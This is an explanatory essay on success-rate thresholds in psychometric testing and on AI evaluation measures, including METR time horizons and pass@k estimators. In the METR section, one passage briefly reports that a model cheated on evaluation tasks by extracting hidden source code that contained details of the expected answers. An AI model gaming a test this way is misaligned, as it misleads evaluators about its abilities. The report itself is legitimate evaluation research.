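The usual argument for a high response probability is that "can" implies mastery. If half of the people with a certain score fail a question, it seems wrong to say that people with that score can answer it. Kolstad accepts that this is a reason to go well above 50 percent, but it isn't a reason to choose 80 percent in particular. Values of 70, 75 or 85 percent would be just as consistent with the argument and give quite different results. The 1992 survey also didn't need RP80 to be comparable with the 1985 one, because analysts apply the response probability only when they report the results and could have recalculated the 1985 results with any other value.

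A high response probability also leads testers to underestimate how many people will answer a question correctly. When testers use a question's position on the scale to predict who will get it right, they can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person who scores above the question's position but gets it wrong, and a false negative is a person who scores below it but gets it right. Raising the response probability moves the question up the scale, which reduces the false positives and increases the false negatives. For example, RP80 places one of the prose tasks at 317. Nearly half of all adults answered it correctly, but only about a quarter scored above 317. Kolstad objects that the RP80 convention requires readers to dismiss all the other successes as accidents.

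A 50 percent threshold produces the fewest total errors. If a person answers correctly with probability p, predicting success is wrong with probability 1 − p and predicting failure is wrong with probability p, so success is the better prediction whenever p is above one half. Kolstad also argues that RP50 balances false positives and false negatives. This is true if about as many people score just above the question's position as just below it. If many more score above it than below it, most of the errors will be false positives.

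Counting errors in this way assumes that both kinds are equally bad. Suppose a false positive costs F and a false negative costs N. Predicting success then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and predicting failure has an expected cost of pN, so it is better to predict success when

p > F / (F + N)

A threshold of 80 percent is right if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, and two thirds is right if it is twice as bad. Someone who wants to be sure that people *cannot* do a task is more concerned about false negatives, and so needs a low threshold.

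Kolstad also prefers 50 percent because any higher value penalises questions with low discrimination. These questions measure ability poorly, but a higher threshold makes them look as if they demand a lot of it. The gradual question above, for example, moved up by 2.77 units between RP50 and RP80, while the steep one moved up by only 0.69. Kolstad also points out that moving the questions up the scale is mathematically equivalent to moving the people down. On the 1992 survey's document scale, which covers forms, tables and graphs, going from RP50 to RP65 has the same effect as subtracting 17 to 20 points from every adult's score. He knows of no testing programme that subtracts points in this way, probably because the public would not accept it.

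Another reason is that the points for high success rates are harder to estimate precisely. The curve for a question is steepest at its 50 percent point and flattens as it approaches 100 percent, so a small error in estimating the curve shifts the higher points further along the scale. For the letter about the credit card bill, the National Research Council gives a margin of uncertainty of three points at RP50 (245 to 248), four points at RP67 and five points at RP80. The margin becomes very large at 90 percent and above.

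Kolstad's most unusual argument is about a person who misses a question whose difficulty equals their score. To end up with that score, the person must have got some other question right instead. Kolstad starts with an irregular pattern of answers and replaces right answers on harder questions with right answers on easier ones, until the person has answered all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. The hardest question answered correctly in such a pattern has a response probability of about 50 percent, and the average in the 1992 prose data was 51 percent. He concludes that a person who misses a question at this point has usually answered a harder one correctly instead, and so has mastered the skill that the test measures.

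This argument is reasonable for a survey of general skill, where no particular question is important, but it is much weaker when the task itself matters. For example, being able to interpret a difficult poem does not protect a patient who misreads the dose on a medicine bottle.

### Huynh's derivation of two thirds

The psychometrician Huynh Huynh gave a mathematical argument for a value close to 67 percent in 1998. It uses the statistical concept of information, which measures how precisely an answer helps to locate a person's ability. In the two-parameter model, the information from a question is

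information = a² × P(1 − P)

This is largest when P = 1/2. A question that a person is almost certain to get right or wrong reveals little about the person's ability. Robert Mislevy, one of the psychometricians who had proposed the 80 percent point, called it a "curious paradox" that the questions that reveal the most about a person's ability are those whose results are hardest to predict from that ability.

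Huynh divided the information between right and wrong answers by multiplying it by the probability of each. Leaving out a², which is fixed for any one question, the two parts are

right answer: P × P(1 − P) = P²(1 − P)

wrong answer: (1 − P) × P(1 − P) = P(1 − P)²

The part for right answers, P²(1 − P), is largest at P = 2/3, where its derivative, P(2 − 3P), is zero. The part for wrong answers is largest at P = 1/3. The two parts add up to P(1 − P), which again is largest at 1/2. For multiple-choice questions, the part for right answers is largest at 74 percent, the value that NAEP adopted.

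The two-thirds result therefore depends on counting only the information from right answers. Kolstad notes that counting all the information gives about 50 percent again, and concludes that theory gives no definitive guidance on how high the response probability should be. According to the National Research Council, the designers of the bookmark method nevertheless used a later version of Huynh's analysis as their technical reason for recommending 67 percent.

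Baldwin (2018), in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67*, argues that the formula behind the two-thirds result is incorrect, because in the relevant model a right answer, a wrong answer and the question as a whole all carry the same information. This is easy to check for the two-parameter model. The information in an observed answer is the negative of the second derivative, with respect to θ, of the logarithm of its probability. If P is the probability of a right answer, the logarithm of P has the first derivative a(1 − P) and the second derivative −a²P(1 − P). For a wrong answer, the logarithm of 1 − P has the first derivative −aP and the same second derivative. Both answers therefore carry information of a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. The peak moves to two thirds only when this information is multiplied by P.

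Baldwin also argues that the approach of maximising information uses the wrong likelihood function, the formula for how probable the data are under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Information measures how well a question helps to estimate someone's ability. Even if the derivation were correct, it would not be obvious why a person should count as able to answer a question at the point where it is most informative.

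### Choosing a value for a purpose

The National Research Council treated the choice as a judgment about which reasonable people may disagree. It said the choice should take into account the aims of the test, how people use the results, the consequences of that use, and how hard the questions are for the test takers. A licensing exam calls for a high value because examiners need to be confident that those who pass have mastered the subject. A lower value may suit a survey that doesn't report individual scores or lead to decisions about individuals. The committee also criticised the 1992 survey's technical manual for not fully documenting the reasons for choosing 80 percent.

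The committee hoped an experiment would help it choose a response probability for the 2003 survey. In July 2004 it brought together 42 specialists in adult education for a bookmark session with the 1992 tasks. Some tables of panelists worked with a response probability of 50 percent, some with 67 and some with 80, and each table had a booklet with the tasks in the corresponding order. If the panelists had a definite idea of what a person with basic literacy can do, all the tables should have arrived at about the same minimum score. To compensate for the different instructions, those working with 80 percent should have placed their bookmarks earlier in the booklet, since a person has an 80 percent chance of success on fewer tasks.

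The panelists' bookmarks tended to move in the right direction, but not enough to keep the minimum scores the same. Most of the differences in bookmark placement were too small to be statistically significant, while most of the differences in minimum scores were significant. The largest gap for the "basic" level was on the quantitative scale, which covers arithmetic in everyday situations. The median bookmark was at question 11 in the RP50 group and question 14 in the RP80 group, the opposite of the expected order. The minimum scores were 235 and 283, so 25 percent of adults would have fallen below the basic level under the RP50 standard and 52 percent under the RP80 standard. Each of these groups had only about nine panelists, so the exact figures are uncertain.

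In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of 37 panelists correctly described how they would have moved their bookmarks under a different response probability, so most of them understood the idea. One possible explanation is that they had marked the tasks that a person "can" do in the ordinary sense, which has no percentage attached. Baldwin takes such findings as a sign that panelists are not making the judgment the method requires. The National Research Council, however, noted that people generally find probabilities hard to interpret and did not think this discredited the method.

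The results did not favour any one response probability. The panelists found 50 percent hard to apply, and the committee considered 80 percent too strict for a survey with such low stakes. It chose 67 percent, the value recommended by the method's designers, and described it as a compromise. The National Academies, the council's parent organisation, acknowledged in the report's summary that some people in the health field would argue for 80 percent, because mistakes with health materials can be serious.

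### A share of people or one person's chance

In 1990, the statistician Paul Holland distinguished two ways to understand the probabilities in item response theory. An 80 percent chance of a right answer may mean that 80 out of every 100 people with the same ability answer the question correctly. Or it may mean that a single person would answer correctly 80 percent of the time if they could be asked the same question repeatedly under the same conditions.

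Suppose 100 adults who score 280 attempt the letter about the credit card bill, and 80 succeed. Perhaps each of the 100 had an 80 percent chance, and those who succeeded might have failed on another day. Or perhaps 80 of them can always write such a letter and the other 20 never can, for instance because they have never had a credit card and don't understand the bill. The survey's data, and the curve fitted to them, would be the same in both cases.

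Only repeated attempts could tell the two cases apart, but real surveys ask each person each question once, and people remember questions they have already answered. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld illustrated the problem in 1959 by imagining an interviewer who asks a man the same question many times and washes the man's brain after each answer. A theory of how people solve a problem might still support the individual reading. *Are attributes in “true” diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct*, a paper about models that infer which skills a student has mastered, considers the argument that a model of the specific steps in solving a problem can give an individual's chance of success, while a model of a broad skill such as algebra gives only the share of a group that succeeds.

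Descriptions of test results often mix the two readings. The OECD places a person at the point on the scale where he or she has a 67 percent probability of completing "a random set of items", and a question at the point where a random sample of adults has a 67 percent probability of completing it. The sample must consist of adults with the corresponding score, because the whole population's success rate on a question doesn't vary along the scale. The person's 67 percent is also ambiguous, because an average over a set of questions doesn't show how reliably the person answers each one.

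For a survey, the share of people who succeed is usually enough. A government can estimate how many adults would misunderstand a warranty without knowing whether the same adults would misunderstand it every time. But the mastery argument treats the success rate as each person's own chance of success. The 1992 survey's analysts chose 80 percent to be confident that adults at that point on the scale could succeed consistently, but the survey had not measured anyone's consistency on a task. An employer who hires one person from a group with an 80 percent success rate might get someone who fails one time in five, or someone who fails every time. A tester can measure an AI model's own chance of success on a single task by repeating the task, because each attempt can start with no memory of the last.

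## Fixed success rates applied to AI models

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, has AI models attempt each of its tasks several times and measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon, estimated from the results, is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. Both percentages are success thresholds like the ones used in human testing, and a model's two horizons can differ by a factor of ten.

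### From human times to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used a value supplied by an expert.

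The people who attempt the tasks have no previous knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the code. According to the page, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

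The model makes about six to eight attempts at each task, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results, separately for each model. A METR research note from March 2026 gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory (IRT). The numbers h and β are specific to the model, and β determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The horizon at any other success threshold q follows from the same two numbers:

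horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

When q is 80 percent, 1/q − 1 is one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon is h/4 if β is 1 and h/16 if β is 0.5.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a horizon for any success rate, not only 50 percent. METR's reasons for not using a much higher rate are practical, and don't address how reliable a model must be before people would say that it can do a task. METR says that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that broken tasks would affect the result much more. As in human testing, the 50 percent point is the easiest to estimate precisely. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in January 2026 that the 80 percent horizon was "kind of an afterthought".

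In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 percent horizon of any model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the 50 percent figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities.

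In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts in which it had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

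### How far the threshold moves the claim

On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. The March METR note also reports a fit that uses the same slope for every model, which gives Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about five. This fit better predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, so separate slopes seem to add more noise than information. The common slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling reduces the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by about 45 percent.

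The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in 2025, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the two curves give these horizons at other thresholds:

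| Success threshold | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 per doubling | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 67% | 5 hours 17 minutes | 6 hours 56 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 57 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 24 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 3.6 minutes | 10 minutes |

A model's time horizon at 80 percent success is about 5 times shorter than at 50 percent on the logistic curve, and about 3 times shorter with a constant failure rate. At 99 percent, it is about 200 times shorter on the logistic curve and 69 times shorter with a constant failure rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent can therefore have a horizon of only minutes at 99 percent, based on the same results.

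Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is an arbitrary and low threshold. When commentators worried that Claude Mythos had "broken" METR's graph by solving nearly all the tasks, he replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at a threshold of 80 percent, and even more at 95. He is right that the 50 percent horizon is a poor measure of reliability. Kwa similarly argues that some tasks are worth handing over to a model only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are harmful and hard to detect.

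People would also find a very high threshold hard to meet. The March note mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, so they would only just meet a 99 percent threshold even on those. METR's human times don't show how reliable people are on longer tasks, because they come only from successful attempts. A task that METR describes as taking 12 hours takes about that long for people who finish it, but most professionals might not finish it.

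The threshold can also change which of two models looks better. METR's original curves give each model its own slope, so the ranking of two models can reverse, just as the ranking of two questions can in human testing. Suppose one model has a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.4 per doubling, and another has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8. At 80 percent, the first model's horizon is 43 minutes and the second's is 72 minutes. With a common slope, the ranking can't reverse, because raising the threshold shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. Since the common slope predicts new results better, a reversal in METR's published figures could easily be due to noise in the estimated slopes.

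### What results near 50 percent leave open

Ord's curve and a logistic one are difficult to tell apart on tasks that a model completes about half the time. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.96 per doubling has the same height and steepness as Ord's at the 50 percent point. For tasks between half and twice as long as the 50 percent horizon, the two curves differ by less than three percentage points. Yet the 99 percent horizon is 1/28 as long as the 50 percent horizon on this logistic curve and 1/69 as long on Ord's.

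METR's suite has too few tasks to detect differences of that size. Its 228 tasks cover about 16 doublings of task length, or about 14 tasks per doubling. If a model always succeeds on a third of these tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate over 14 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly reduce this error.

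The curve with a slope of 0.6 is easier to distinguish from Ord's on long tasks. For tasks four times as long as the 50 percent horizon, it predicts success in 23 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent on Ord's curve. But results on long tasks don't show how often a model fails on short ones. For example, one version of the logistic curve in the March note is multiplied by 0.995, to allow for some chance of failure on even the easiest task. With a slope of 0.6, this changes the 50 percent horizon by about 1 percent, but shortens the 99 percent horizon from about 1/200 of the 50 percent horizon to about 1/450. A model that never succeeded more than 98 percent of the time would have no 99 percent horizon.

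The note compared several other curves on tasks left out of the fit. A Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task, did about as well as most of the logistic versions. Across the reasonable methods, the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about 2.

The 80 percent horizon is especially sensitive to the choice of curve because METR doesn't estimate it separately. Kwa explains that the curve's formula has only two numbers to adjust, too few to fit the top and bottom independently. If a model gets better at tasks it completes about 20 percent of the time, the curve can become flatter and the model's 80 percent horizon can go down.

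Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it. As an experiment, the METR note changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes succeeded. These better results lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9, but nearly doubled its 80 percent horizon, to over 2 hours. Extending the curve fitted to the real results to 99 percent would give a horizon of about 19 seconds, which mainly reflects how the formula handles a few failures on easy tasks.

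Kwa estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. At the length where Ord's curve predicts 99 percent success, the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 97.5 percent. The expected number of failures in 300 tasks is therefore about 3 under Ord's curve and about 7 or 8 under the logistic curve, so even 300 tasks would not always show which curve is more accurate. The tasks must also be diverse, because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that the model fails in practice.

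Estimating a model's 99 percent horizon requires that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be faulty. A faulty task might have an error in its scoring program or leave out information that the model needs. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible for such reasons, even a perfect model would score only 98 percent, and its estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at higher success thresholds to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have risen at similar rates. This is weak evidence, since both horizons are read off the same two-parameter curve for each model. If every model's curve had the same slope, the two horizons would rise at exactly the same rate, even if models were becoming much more reliable on easy tasks or not improving on them at all.

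Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in the success threshold can also change a horizon greatly between 2 and 30 minutes, because the success rate is nearly the same throughout that range.

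The human times are uncertain. The March note estimates that 80 percent of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and that 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how these uncertainties affect METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore support claims about the speed of progress better than claims that a particular model can do tasks of a particular length.

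### A typical task or a random one

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" may therefore mean either that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a typical one-hour task. A third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier, with eight times the odds of success, and a third are harder, with one-eighth the odds. The model succeeds on 97 percent of the easier tasks and 33 percent of the harder ones. Its average is 70 percent, because the harder tasks lower it more than the easier ones raise it. If the model had a 50 percent chance on a typical task, the other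 two rates would be 89 and 11 percent, and the average would still be 50. The two meanings therefore agree at 50 percent and differ at higher thresholds.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis based on item response theory, gave each task its own difficulty, which depended partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a random amount specific to the task. The random amount varied so much that a sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for models as average tasks 22 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the analysis put the 80 percent horizon at about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. It concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons were roughly ten times too long, because METR was describing typical tasks and users need to know about randomly chosen ones.

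Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task meaning. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the results near one hour include unusually hard and unusually easy tasks, and METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length. The reanalysis's author accepted that it had been wrong to say that METR's figures described typical tasks, but doubted that they described random tasks either, since the reanalysis had to average explicitly over the spread of difficulties to get its random-task figures. A statistician who works with METR answered that when a curve is fitted without a separate difficulty for each task, the spread affects the curve's shape. Tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests make the curve flatter, which shortens the 80 percent horizon.

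The statistician agreed that the random-task horizon is the right one to report, but had built a similar model that gave a very different answer. Its 80 percent horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas those in the reanalysis were ten times shorter than METR's. The statistician attributed this to the reanalysis treating experts' estimates of human times like measured times. If an expert estimates that a task takes one hour when it really takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Such errors would make difficulty seem to vary more than it does, and so shorten the random-task horizon. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The reanalysis's author agreed that this could explain the difference.

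The tenfold correction is probably too large. One method in the March note averages the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. This average includes hard and easy tasks in the same proportions as the suite, so it estimates success on a random task without assuming anything about difficulty. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods in the note gave 80 percent horizons within about a factor of two of each other. By the note's estimate, correcting for errors in the human times would raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent.

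Nguyen and Fithian avoid the ambiguity by defining the success rate at each length as the average over tasks drawn from a stated population, and the horizon as the length where this average equals the threshold. This is the random-task meaning, which is the appropriate one for someone who gives a model whatever tasks come up, provided they resemble the ones in the suite.

### When the test-taker can try again

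A model with a 50 percent success rate across randomly chosen tasks may succeed more or less often than that on any one of them. METR checked this by running GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

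A first success therefore helps predict the next attempt. If the mixed tasks had an average success probability of one half, a model that had succeeded once on a randomly chosen task would succeed again on that task about 83 percent of the time. If every task had a success probability of one half, the figure would be 50 percent. The 50 percent horizon would be the same in both cases.

Nguyen and Fithian include this in their version of item response theory. For a model with a given ability and a task with a given difficulty, the usual formula predicts one chance of success, P. They treat P as an average and let the actual success probability, p, vary around it:

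variance of p = ρ × P(1 − P)

The number ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same model at the same task, after accounting for ability and difficulty. If ρ is close to 0, p is close to the predicted value for every pair of model and task. If ρ is close to 1, the model either always succeeds or always fails in nearly every pair.

An evaluator can judge whether a model can do a particular task by having it repeat the task, without needing a scale. A scale helps predict results on tasks that nobody has tried. For that, a hundred attempts by one model are less useful than one attempt by each of a hundred models, because one model's attempts all reflect the same strengths and weaknesses. The 1992 adult literacy survey had about 26,000 test-takers, while Nguyen and Fithian had 26.

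A single ability scale also assumes that a more capable test-taker has a better chance on every question, but AI models often improve much more on some kinds of task than others. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded on a METR task that involved training a small chatbot, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Both models failed every time on another task. When the March note left out the publicly available tasks, including five research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did particularly well, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The note attributes the drop to the large effect that a few tasks can have on the result.

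The differences between fields are larger still. According to Kwa, METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect how long it takes a person, and a model's success rate. A time horizon has no clear meaning if a model's success rate doesn't fall as tasks take people longer.

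OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's everyday research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two points would cross 50 percent at a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's suite becomes unreliable. The agents, the tasks and the methods of estimating time all differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much METR's tasks overstate the models' abilities. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

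One response is to use several ability scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates test questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as the knowledge or reasoning they require. For each kind, a model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single number, but the scores still depend on the success threshold. Requiring 80 percent success would lower every score, especially on scales where the model's success rate falls gradually as demand rises.

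The Epoch Capabilities Index, also based on item response theory, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Unlike METR's scale, the score isn't tied to an outside unit such as human time. The index can rank models without a success threshold, but a buyer can't tell from a score which tasks a model can do. That requires choosing a success rate and finding the tasks on which the model reaches it.

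## Counting one success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can run a short program written by a model, see whether it works, and ask for another if it doesn't. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), took it from a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues, who had a model turn pseudocode into programs. They generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

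Most earlier work had scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This penalises correct programs that differ from the reference, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched it more closely than correct ones. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 percent at least once with 100 attempts at each.

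### The formula and its estimator

A model that succeeds at a task with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues give Codex's success probability on three of the HumanEval problems. The formula turns these into very different chances of at least one success:

| Success probability p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
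|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

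Five separate attempts can't include the same failure twice, so the chance that five attempts drawn from the ten recorded ones are all failures is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.22. The chance of at least one success is therefore 0.78. Using 2/10 as the value of p in the first formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, because this treats each attempt as if it were put back before the next is drawn. The chance of drawing a failure then stays at 8/10 every time, and the chance of drawing only failures is 0.33.

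The simpler method gives the true pass@5 only when the observed success rate equals p, and two successes in ten attempts don't show that p is 0.2. If many testers each made ten attempts with a model whose true p is 0.2, some would see no successes and others would see four or five. The true pass@5 is 0.67, but their simple estimates would average only 0.59, because an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Estimates from Chen and colleagues' formula would average 0.67, because each group of five attempts has a (1 − p)⁵ chance of containing only failures, so the expected share of such groups is also (1 − p)⁵.

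The simple method's error shrinks as n grows but doesn't disappear even when n is more than five times k. A developer who used it could therefore get a better score just by running more attempts.

The formula's estimates are right on average but can still be imprecise. When n equals k, the formula gives either 0 or 1 for each problem. Six successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 1, because every group of five must include a success. But a model with p = 0.6 would fail five times in a row about once in a hundred. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

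The formula also gives meaningless results if n counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) reports that some tools for ranking coding agents set n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that pass. A program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although both programs fail. Unit tests aren't independent attempts, because they all examine the same program. On simulated data, three agents scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with this mistake and between 0 and 0.125 without it. The paper describes the mistake as current practice, but the only implementation it shows is the researchers' own, so it is hard to say how common the mistake is.

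Jiang and colleagues also ran a coding agent once on each of five real repair tasks. On average, its repairs passed 80 percent of the tests, but only one of the five solved its task. One of the failed repairs passed all 644 tests of the software's existing functions but failed both tests for the fault it was meant to fix.

### Averages over many problems

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. Applying the formula to the benchmark's average success rate instead would give a result that is far too high. With a 28.8 percent chance on every HumanEval problem, Codex would have solved nearly all of them within 100 attempts. It left about 30 percent unsolved because its chance on those problems was very small or zero.

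How fast pass@k rises therefore depends on how many problems have a success probability close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of such problems follows a power law, the unsolved share does too at large k. Each doubling of k would then reduce the unsolved share by the same proportion, and every problem would eventually be solved.

The research group Epoch AI found a less hopeful pattern on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 tried 290 problems 32 times each:

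| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

The first doubling of the number of attempts cut the unsolved share by about 8 percent in relative terms, and the last cut it by less than 3 percent. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50 percent of the problems, however many attempts it made. It then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had the model try each one 100 more times, bringing the total to 132 attempts per problem. The model solved none of them. These failures don't show whether its chance of success is zero or just very small. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, its chance of solving the problem in one attempt is 1/1,024, and there is an 88 percent chance that all 132 attempts fail.

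The best configuration also changes with k. A high temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. When a developer reports the best score for each value of k, the two scores may come from different configurations of the same model.

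### Where one success is enough

The case for pass@k is strongest when someone can easily check each attempt. If a model repairs a fault in 30 percent of attempts, a programmer with good tests has a 97 percent chance of getting a working repair within ten attempts, and will need between three and four attempts on average. The failed attempts only waste some computing time. Safety testers also often give a model several attempts at a dangerous task, because a criminal could keep trying too.

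Counting one success in k attempts suits mathematics because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of about three hours' worth of computing. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Mathematicians can build on that proof even if the model would not find it again in another hundred attempts.

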